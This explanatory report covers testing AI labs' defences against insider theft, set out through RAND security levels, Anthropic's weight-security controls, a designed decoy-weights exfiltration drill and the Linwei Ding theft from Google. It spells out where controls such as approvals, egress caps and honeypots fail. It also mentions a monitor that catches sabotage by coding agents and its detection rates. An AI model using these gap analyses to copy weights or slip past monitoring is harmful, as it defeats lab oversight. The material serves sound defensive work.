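# Testing AI labs' defences against insider theft, sabotage and misused credentials

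## Insider threats at AI labs and the ways to test for them

An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use that access to harm it, or that someone else will use their access to do so. At an AI lab, meaning a company that trains large AI models, employees, contractors and the staff of partner firms all have such access. The harm can be a stolen model, a leaked dataset, a secretly sabotaged training run or an unauthorised change to a chatbot's standing instructions. A lab can test its defences by staging these acts under supervision, with harmless stand-ins for the real assets, and recording which defences work.

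RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models). The experts mostly agreed that the risk from insiders is significant and deserves significant effort, though they disagreed about many other things, including what it would take to stop a foreign intelligence service.

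### Who counts as an insider, and why valid access is a problem

A malicious insider means to cause harm, and may be a disgruntled engineer, an employee who has been bribed or blackmailed, or someone who applied for the job in order to steal. A careless insider causes harm without meaning to, for example by talking too freely at a conference or leaving a copy of a sensitive file on a badly protected server. A compromised insider is someone whose credential (a password, key, token or badge) is being used by an outsider acting under that person's name. The person may have lent the credential or may not know that anyone else has it. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass started on an employee's personal computer, in media software with a flaw for which a patch had existed for more than two years. In April 2026, according to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security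 Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

Training reduces carelessness but hardly helps against theft, so a lab needs to know which kind of insider it faces before choosing a remedy. These differences matter less to a tester, because the commands come from a valid account whoever is typing. Similarly, RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them. A lab can also treat an AI agent that holds credentials as an insider. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that internal coding assistants with broad access to a company's code might show restricted material to staff who aren't authorised to see it.

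Firewalls, login pages and prompt software updates are meant to keep unauthorised people out. They do not stop a researcher who logs in with her own security key, opens a file her job entitles her to open, and sends a copy somewhere it should not go. The access log shows an authorised user reading an authorised file. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, so the start of a theft at an AI lab may look much like ordinary research.

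The remaining controls restrict or detect the act itself: narrower permissions, a second person's approval, a cap on how fast data can leave, and an alarm for unusual volumes or destinations. Colleagues can also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of exfiltration (moving protected data out of an organisation without authorisation). In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only thieves whom investigators caught, so it probably overstates how often colleagues notice.

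### What a lab has to protect

Most of the published work concerns model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Someone who steals them avoids nearly all of the cost, because training a model is far more expensive than running it. RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a US cent or less to run a model for a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could also remove the developer's safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version. The size of the weights helps defenders, since a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and that much data is hard to move unnoticed.

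Training data is also bulky, but a lab has less exclusive control over it because much of it comes from public sources or commercial sellers. Research know-how, by contrast, is valuable and can be passed on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A later section covers their work on protecting research know-how.

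Two further assets, system prompts and training jobs, need protection mainly against change. A system prompt gives a deployed model standing instructions before any user's message. Its secrecy may matter little, but one edit reaches every user at once. A training job is a computation that can occupy a large cluster of processors for weeks, and a person with permission to alter its code or settings can waste that time or damage the resulting model. The last asset on the list is credentials, which give access to all the others.

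RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights and excludes integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised change. Readers can therefore learn something about the security of a lab's weights from the RAND security level it announces, but rather little about the security of its prompts. Some controls help against both theft and tampering. One is to compare the software in use frequently with a secured reference copy, which RAND calls a gold image. A mismatch shows that somebody has changed the software, deliberately or by mistake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project with a wider scope, to adapt its general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to AI systems. It covers training and test data and configuration as well as weights.

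### RAND's attacker grades and security levels

RAND based its scale of security levels (SLs) on five grades of attacker operation, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). It listed 38 ways in which an attacker might get at the weights, and experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each grade. RAND generally put a defence against a given attack into the lowest security level whose corresponding grade scored above 1 for that attack. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

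| Attacker grade | People, time and budget for one operation | Level that should withstand it | Testing that the 2024 benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Internal review at least once a year |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Outside review and penetration test; phishing drills on staff |
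| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and far more access | SL3 | Continuous penetration testing; a well-funded outside red team with employee credentials |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 | Trial exfiltration of weights; occasional integrity tests of employees |
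| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. On RAND's scale of security levels, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while SL5 requires only that this claim be plausible. In 2024 RAND held that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that special-purpose SL5 facilities for running trained models can now be built with proven technology, provided that their users accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

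SL3 is the relevant level for insider threats. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 should withstand a disgruntled employee acting alone or a criminal group attacking from outside. RAND groups these two different opponents together because defending against them costs about the same. SL3 does not guarantee protection against an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, because that operation has a state's money and expertise behind it, which puts it in OC4 or OC5 under RAND's definitions. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between basic and sophisticated insiders.

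RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 shows the kinds of controls a tester would check. It requires weights to be stored in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make extra copies. Staff may read the weights directly only inside an isolated network, and no electronic storage may leave that network. Other staff use reviewed software that returns only results, or run their own code in an environment that limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests limiting output-limited access to 100 people, access to the isolated network to 50 and the ability to make copies to 20. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights.

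RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes 262 controls adapted from NIST's Special Publication 800-53. They address 31 highly feasible attack vectors (routes to the weights) and are designed so that a company can introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. The result is closer to a checklist than the 2024 benchmark, which expressly declined to be a standard. Separate controls are easier to test, because each one specifies what should happen and a test can show whether it does. The timetable looks short for a lab that starts with few defences, judging by the 2024 benchmark, which called for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger.

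The 2024 benchmark says that the outside red team (the people who play the attacker) should receive the system's design and code, as well as employee credentials so that it can test insider threats. The team can ask for any further access that would let it test another part of the system. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if either is breached. This rule is strict, but it is sensible for insider threats because insiders often start out past the first layer.

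All of this rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about whether SL3 should be slightly stricter or slightly looser. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered caps on output extremely useful, and others considered them ineffective. RAND also includes honeypots at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that triggers an alert when anyone opens it, but reports that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. A lab could settle some of these disputes for its own systems by testing the measures.

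### The kinds of test

In the AI industry, "red-teaming" usually means writing prompts that try to draw harmful answers out of a model. The tests described here examine the organisation instead, since a model's refusal to answer dangerous requests doesn't make it harder to steal.

A researcher with legitimate access might copy a model's weights to a server outside the approved environment. A lab can test its defences against this in several ways, which vary widely in cost.

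In a tabletop exercise, staff spend an afternoon talking through how they would respond to an incident, without touching any system. The discussion might reveal that nobody on the night shift has authority to suspend a senior researcher's account, or that the legal department would hear of the incident two days late. Because the exercise assumes that an alert has come in, it cannot test whether the lab's systems would raise one.

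A configuration check compares the settings in force with the rule they are meant to enforce. For the copying researcher, the rule might be two-party authorisation, under which access to a sensitive asset needs a second person's approval. The engineer would look for every route to the weights that avoids this approval. RAND names some common ones, including a function that forces a change through without review and direct access to files that people ordinarily reach through a controlled tool. Such checks take little effort, and software can repeat them daily. But their value depends heavily on which limits they test, as RAND's illustrative figures for output caps show. A server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour would need about 285 years to leak a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests that approved researchers might each receive a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps fifty accounts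 in all. Fifty full quotas come to 600 gigabytes a year, far above RAND's example of an aggregate limit, 1 percent of the weights a year. A check that confirmed only the individual quotas would therefore pass a system with no effective overall limit.

In a purple-team exercise, the red team works with the blue team (the defenders who should detect and stop the attack). The red team carries out the theft one step at a time, using a decoy file, a harmless marked file that stands in for the weights. After each step, both teams check the records to see whether the system blocked the step, whether it logged it, and whether an alert reached a person who could act. The method is good at finding gaps, and the teams can fix some of them on the spot, but it takes several days of skilled people's time. Because the defenders know when to look and what to look for, the exercise doesn't show whether they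 would have noticed the theft on an ordinary working day.

A covert red team test is the only method that measures how long defenders really take to detect an attack, from the harmful act to the moment somebody recognises it. Only a small control team knows that the test is running. It supervises the test and can stop it, and written rules of engagement say what the testers may do. This is also the most expensive method and the most likely to do damage. RAND's benchmark calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding. The result covers only the routes that the team had time to try, and a failed attempt does not show that the next attacker would fail. A hired tester with an employee's login also lacks the employee's years of knowledge about where things are and who pays attention. Giving the team the design and code partly makes up for this.

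A lab can also add simulated records of the theft to its activity logs and check whether detection software or analysts pick them out from the real entries. One set of logs can hold hundreds of variations, enough to estimate what share of harmful acts the defenders catch and how many false alarms they accept to catch them. This method doesn't test preventive controls, because nobody attempts the theft. It also assumes that a real theft would leave the records that the testers invented. If the researcher's actual route to the weights produces no log entry, the test will overstate the lab's ability to detect the theft.

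It makes sense to run the cheap tests first. If a lab keeps no log of access to its weights, a configuration check can find that in an hour, while a covert team might spend an expensive month finding the same thing. A covert test is worth the money once the lab has closed the known gaps and needs to find out whether people respond to suspicious activity.

### What outsiders can learn about the results

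Labs rarely publish the results of these tests. RAND accepts, reasonably, that companies cannot responsibly share some information about their own defences, since a list of open gaps would help the next attacker. But this means outsiders cannot confirm what a lab says about its security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3, which may be right, but there are no public test results to check the estimate against.

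The evidence has to come from real incidents at AI companies and from tests done elsewhere. The incidents, pieced together from court records, company statements and press reports, show which control failed and suggest a test that would have exposed the weakness. They do not show how often the same control succeeds, because prevented thefts seldom become news. Government red teams and financial regulators have published results from covert tests of other organisations, and researchers have measured detection with simulated insiders in real company logs. These findings apply well where a lab resembles any other employer, such as in handling passwords and alerts, but less well to protecting a terabyte of weights that several dozen researchers need to use every day.

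## Stealing model weights: Anthropic's controls and how to test them

Anthropic has described its protections for model weights in enough detail for a reader to devise a test for each one. In May 2025 it released its model Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the security half of the standard, which aims to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. The standard lists the RAND report among the guidance to follow, but ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

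Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for the standard but described only a few in detail. It also wrote that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". A bypass may exist for a good reason, such as emergency repairs, but an insider who knows about it can use it too. A tester should therefore ask for the list of exceptions before designing any tests.

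### What a tester should see if each control works

Two-party authorisation is the control closest to the weights. An Anthropic employee who needs access to them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which recommended that nobody have standing access to critical production systems and that anyone who needs access ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time.

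A tester should check that the system refuses requests made without the key or without a reason, and that it doesn't let people approve their own requests. These checks take minutes. The approving colleague is harder to test. Someone who handles several requests a day from people she knows will probably approve most of them quickly, so the test should include a request whose stated reason doesn't fit the researcher's project. If she approves it without questioning it, the rule still leaves a useful record but does little to stop an insider. The tester should also check separately that a copy already in progress stops when the permission expires, because a system that only refuses new logins would let it finish.

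Egress limits cap how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Weights are so large that a low cap makes them slow to steal, which gives defenders time to respond, and unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It also reported that work on them had forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped its detection and response. In a test, the cap should hold whichever exit the volunteer uses. A long, steady transfer below the cap should also raise an alarm, because an alarm that responds only to sudden peaks would leave defenders unaware of a slow theft.

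Software allowlisting lets a computer run only programs the company has approved. Anthropic uses it on employees' devices and expects it to block less sophisticated malware. To test it, the volunteer tries to start a harmless program that isn't on the list. The laptop should block the program and report the attempt. But passing this test is only weak evidence of protection against a thief on the staff, who can probably do everything with tools the company approved for ordinary work. The control mainly helps against outsiders trying to infect an employee's laptop. The tester should also note that Anthropic's description covers employees' devices and does not mention the servers on which researchers run their code.

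An insider might also weaken the other controls by changing the code that runs them. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires cryptographically signed changes, extra reviews for some changes, and a designated team to own each critical part. A tester can propose a clearly sensitive change to a test copy of the system, such as a higher egress limit for one destination. The system should reject the change if it is unsigned and hold it for the owning team's review if it is signed. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so the tester can also check how the system classifies the proposal. If a change to a security limit counts as routine, it may get much less human attention than it needs.

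Anthropic also sets up honeypots. Many of RAND's experts doubted their value, but a lab can test its own with fairly little effort. The volunteer opens the decoy, and within minutes an alert should reach an analyst who can see which account and machine were involved. The lab should also count the alerts from ordinary weeks. Backup software and curious colleagues open decoys too, and analysts soon start to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

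### A simulated theft with decoy weights

Even if each of these controls passes its own test, a theft could still succeed because of gaps between them. Simulating the whole theft, from the first request to the cut-off, can find those gaps. The design below, including its time limits, is an invented example.

The lab starts by making a decoy file with the same size, format, naming style and permissions as its real weights, and stores it in the same place. It also lists the file as a sensitive asset in whatever inventory the monitoring software uses. If a smaller or unlabelled file set off no alarm, the lab would not know whether its monitoring had failed or had correctly ignored something harmless. The decoy contains random numbers, so that nobody can use a stray copy, and a hidden marker, so that the control team can find and delete it afterwards.

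The volunteer is a researcher with the normal access for her job. She should not come from the security team, whose members know where the alarms are and may have unusual permissions. She sends the file to a lab-owned server outside the protected environment, so the data never reaches a stranger. Her written authorisation names the file, the destination and the time she must stop.

The checkpoints assume a decoy of 1 terabyte (TB) and an egress limit of 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

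| Checkpoint | What the volunteer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for access and gives a reason that doesn't fit her project | The system demands the hardware key and a reason, and logs both |
| Approval | Waits for a colleague to decide | The colleague refuses or asks for an explanation |
| Copy | Tries to copy the decoy to unapproved storage | The storage rules block the copy and the attempt appears in the log |
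| Transfer | Sends the decoy to the outside server | The rate never exceeds the limit, and the system adds up the total across sessions |
| Alert | Continues the transfer without hiding it | An analyst recognises a possible theft of weights within one hour |
| Cut-off | Continues until somebody stops her | Defenders end the transfer and suspend her access before 10 gigabytes (1 percent) has left |

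If the colleague refuses the request, the control team records a pass and then grants the access itself, so that the lab can still test the copy, the transfer and the alarm. If a control blocks the copying, the team again records a pass and lets the exercise continue. This follows RAND's rule that testers should attack each layer of security separately. The exercise also needs a time limit, because the full transfer would take more than a week at this rate. If nobody has noticed after 24 hours, the team can stop and record a failure to detect the theft.

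Some of the controls described in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* would apply at the copy and transfer stages. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems that contain weights. Storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the credential is valid. The volunteer can test each control once, and each attempt should produce both a refusal and a log entry. A refusal without a log entry is also a finding, because the defenders would not know that someone had tried.

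The lab should start with a purple-team version and, after the repairs, repeat it without telling the approving colleague or the analysts. One run can reveal a gap, but estimating how often the defenders would succeed takes repeated trials, and a later section covers how many.

### How much leaves before the cut-off

Transfer time is the file's size divided by the transfer rate. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), it takes 8,000 seconds to transfer, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 Mbit/s, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. These rates are illustrative, not any lab's settings.

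Suppose the defenders stop the transfer six hours after it starts. At the lower rate, the thief has taken 27 gigabytes (GB), or 2.7 percent of the file. At the higher rate, the thief had the whole file almost four hours before the defenders acted. The defenders were equally fast in both cases, so a lab that reports only its time to detect leaves out how much was stolen.

The 27 GB in the simulation above would fail the cut-off criterion of 10 GB. To pass at 10 Mbit/s, the defenders would have to act within about 2.2 hours. If the lab needs six hours to respond, for instance because no analysts work at night, it could lower the limit to about 3.7 Mbit/s. The lab can then weigh the cost of a night shift against slower connections for its researchers.

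Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and the same 27 GB would be only 0.9 percent of a 3 TB model. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen session, but without an egress limit the thief could still copy out 450 GB in that hour at 1 Gbit/s.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The limit applies to all accounts and all exits together. If ten accounts can each send 10 Mbit/s, the terabyte leaves in about 22 hours.
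- The rate is constant, the clock starts with the first byte, and the cut-off really ends the transfer.
- The thief needs the whole file at its full size. Developers can often compress a model considerably and keep most of its performance, and 27 GB would be a larger share of a compressed copy.
- The thief has taken nothing before. A fragment of the weights is probably useless alone, but 38 interrupted attempts of 27 GB each would add up to more than a terabyte. The system therefore has to keep its count across sessions and weeks.

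An egress limit also covers only the network links on which the lab has installed it. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. It may not apply to a copy between two accounts at the same cloud provider, because that data might never cross the lab's boundary, so the storage rules need their own checkpoint. It also can't protect copies on a partner's servers if the partner controls the outbound links. Anthropic says such partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing. A lab could check this by running the simulation in the partner's environment, with the partner's written permission.

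### Which insiders the standard covers

Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop the volunteer in this simulation. The 2025 standard covers "basic" insiders and excludes "sophisticated" ones, which Anthropic distinguishes by access rather than skill. Basic insiders have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insiders have persistent access or can request time-limited access. A new researcher with no knowledge of security would therefore be a sophisticated insider if she could request access.

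The exclusion covers most of the people two-party authorisation is meant to restrain, since they can request access. RAND's SL3 is stricter in this respect because it should withstand a disgruntled employee acting alone, so a lab could meet ASL-3 as written and still fall short of SL3. To test the narrower ASL-3 claim, the lab should repeat the simulation with a volunteer who has no right to request the weights and see whether she can reach them another way. The version with the ordinary researcher is still worth running, because that researcher has an easy route to the weights.

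Anthropic added the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard, but kept "corporate espionage teams" on the list of attackers that the standard should withstand. This combination led to a public dispute. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's models run on other companies' machines, so the weights can be no safer than those machines. He argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give their company's own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to those machines. He thought Anthropic's defences were unlikely to hold against such a team, so Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy.

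Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. His complaint was about the promise, which covers classes of attacker with no exception for those who seem unlikely to try.

Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including on cloud providers, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky argued that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because people at a partner company who have authorised access are also insiders. His main concern about models at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists, and he thought that keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

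Habryka estimated that Anthropic's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, whereas he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had understood the exclusion to cover people with that authorisation, and did not know why the text instead refers to access to "systems that process model weights".

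Habryka has the better case on the wording. The definition is in a footnote to "internal employees", and few readers would expect that phrase to include a technician at Amazon. Karnofsky's narrower reading also creates a difficulty for Anthropic. A technician who can reach the machine but isn't authorised to access the weights would no longer be an excluded insider, so Anthropic would have to protect the weights from her to meet the standard. It may well do so already. Amazon's Nitro servers, for instance, are designed so that Amazon's own operators can't read customers' data. But someone with physical access to the hardware can try things that a remote operator can't, and no public test settles whether Anthropic's weights would be safe from such an attempt.

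### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that no longer lists the controls required at each level. Anthropic wrote that it had found these lists "overly rigid". ASL-3 still describes how strong the protection should be. The change gives the security team more freedom, but outsiders can no longer compare the company's practice with a list of required controls. The February report names ten notable controls, with a little detail removed for safety reasons, but does not present them as requirements.

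When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, these insiders were still out of scope, along with nation-state attackers who can exploit unknown flaws. The February report explains that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It repeats the disputed definition and still lists corporate espionage among the threats the programme should withstand, so Anthropic has not resolved the ambiguity that Habryka found.

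In its next assessment, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the appendix on weight security among the parts that changed because of concern about cyberattacks.

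Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 to protect its weights and training runs. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building its own data centres. This should help against thefts that don't involve the network. By January 2027 it also wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

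Such monitoring matters most for the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out, since they can get past the access controls by asking. But the roadmap describes a system to build, and a lab can build comprehensive records and still overlook a theft in them. A simple way to measure progress would be to run the decoy simulation before and after the new monitoring starts and compare how much data leaves before the cut-off.

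In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep its weights on isolated networks, with no outside connection, but by May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of finished and altered roadmap goals, reports that by October the company had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to run some of its deployed models in isolated environments in the near future, but had not focused on the accompanying physical security. Isolation would close most of the network routes, making a person carrying out a device a more important threat, so a test of an isolated environment should include an attempt to do this.

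### What the labs say about testing their own security

Anthropic's work on one goal in the archive, "World-class internal red-teaming", gives good evidence about misuse by customers but has no bearing on whether an employee could copy the weights. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. The aim was to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safeguards, that would get past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of filters for biological weapons.

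Anthropic also says that it tests its security. Its 2025 account of ASL-3 mentions red team exercises that simulate attacks and look for oversights in the controls, and says the company will regularly work with outside penetration testers. The ASL-3 standard calls for independent tests by expert red-teamers and for audits of a sample of controls to see whether they work in practice. Anthropic reports that early outside audits produced "important suggestions" for the design, but does not say what they were. It gives no results from the red team exercises and does not say whether any testers started with an employee's access.

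OpenAI's public statements leave similar gaps. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025), OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps runs continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. The results are not public, and the post doesn't mention insiders, although tests this broad would probably reach some of the controls an insider faces. SpecterOps (2026) confirms that it has worked with OpenAI and says it generally looks for permissions that seem reasonable individually but together lead to a critical asset. For instance, a developer's account might inherit access to a code repository that exposes further credentials. This method suits insider testing well because employees start with a set of such permissions.

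OpenAI has since described a larger internal effort in *The defender's window is closing*. More than 250 people took part in a security sprint that covered over 100 service areas, and the process OpenAI describes includes an independent retest of each deployed fix. Retests are a good sign because they show whether a fix works. The numbers of people and service areas show how much effort went in, but not how many simulated attacks succeeded.

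Labs can publish detection figures, as Anthropic has done for the software that watches Claude's coding agents inside the company for signs of sabotage or other misbehaviour. In an early evaluation, included in Anthropic's February 2026 report, this monitor caught 91 percent of 187 artificial examples with subtle attacks and all 37 simpler examples from the UK's AI Security Institute. In daily use it flags about 10,000 items a week. Other software discards common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and around 20 full transcripts. Anthropic did not evaluate the software that discards false alarms, so the share of attacks that a person would eventually notice is probably below 91 percent. The report gives no detection figures for its ten weight-security controls.

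## Moving data and documents out: the Google theft and the recorder found at OpenAI

Egress limits protect model weights because weights are large, but they do almost nothing to protect documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI data centres. At an assumed 100 kilobytes a page, that is 200 megabytes, which would take under three minutes to transfer at the 10 Mbit/s limit in the earlier example. To protect documents and small datasets, a lab has to notice who is moving which files. Google took more than a year and a half to notice Ding's theft, despite having extensive monitoring.

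### The Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest public account of what he did. It is the prosecution's version, but a jury later convicted Ding of stealing the trade secrets it describes.

From 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded confidential material to a personal account with Google Cloud, the company's own cloud service. He copied the contents of files into new documents on his work laptop and uploaded those instead of the originals, which prosecutors say helped him evade immediate detection. The material covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

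Less than a month after the first upload, Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent nearly five months in China that winter and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. He sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His contract with Google barred outside work that conflicted with Google's business, and he did not tell Google about either company.

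Google had many of the controls that a tester would look for. It restricted the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their jobs. Its data-loss software monitored and logged certain transfers, and it reduced network access for employees travelling in China. It also compared door records with logins. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system was meant to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal".

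On 2 December 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. This time Google noticed. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving the company. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this.

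Google found the uploads in its own logs 587 days after they began. No rule or person had flagged them before then. Google's failure to find them in the three weeks after 8 December is harder to excuse, because by then the investigators had Ding's name and a reason to look. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed the statement about deleting it. If Google had searched his history on 8 December, it might have brought in the FBI before he made that copy. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, soon after Google discovered the uploads.

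Prosecutors' count of the stolen files also grew. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, and the February 2025 version at more than 1,000. The two-thousand-page figure comes from the trial. Prosecutors may at first have charged only the files they had already reviewed, but a company in Google's position should expect its first count to be too low.

| Date | What happened | Control that could have acted |
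|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload to a personal account | Data-loss alert |
| June 2022 | Rongshu offers Ding a senior post | Regular declarations of outside work |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Ding stays in China | Travel reports; a manager's questions about the absence |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload to the first account | A running total of each person's transfers |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | A check of public information about outside work |
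| 2 December 2023 | Upload to a second account | Data-loss monitoring, which worked within six days |
| 4 to 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans Ding's badge | Comparison of badge and login records |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding signs the deletion statement | A search of his past transfers; proof of deletion |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns | A leaver check on recent transfers |

The badge entry is the most puzzling. Google had an alert for this situation, but according to prosecutors, camera footage reviewed weeks later exposed the false scans. The alert may have fired without anyone following it up. Or it may not have fired, because it needs a login and a badge scan that disagree, and Ding may not have logged in on those days. Google could have told these explanations apart with a test.

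### What the courts decided

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He also found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government during the months he was uploading files.

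The theft convictions remained in place. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The prison term is nearly twice the top of the standard range of zero to six months, but far below the ten-year maximum for each theft count. A lab probably shouldn't rely on the threat of prison to deter its staff.

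Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October 2026.

### A transfer test with marked records

A lab can adapt this case to its training data. A full training set is large, but the part a rival would most want, such as worked answers that the lab paid experts to write, may be small enough for an insider to take the way Ding took documents. The numbers in the following design are invented.

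The control team writes 1,000 fake records that look like expert answers but contain no real personal or confidential data. Each includes a unique made-up phrase so the team can recognise any copy. The team puts the records in a working data store and gives them the same permissions and sensitivity label as the real records around them. It must keep them out of training runs, because a model trained on them might later repeat the invented facts.

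A volunteer with ordinary access then moves the records to a cloud account that the control team owns. The account should be with the same provider the lab uses, because a rule that allows everything sent to that provider would miss uploads to a private account there. Ding's uploads went to Google's own cloud, where they probably looked like normal business.

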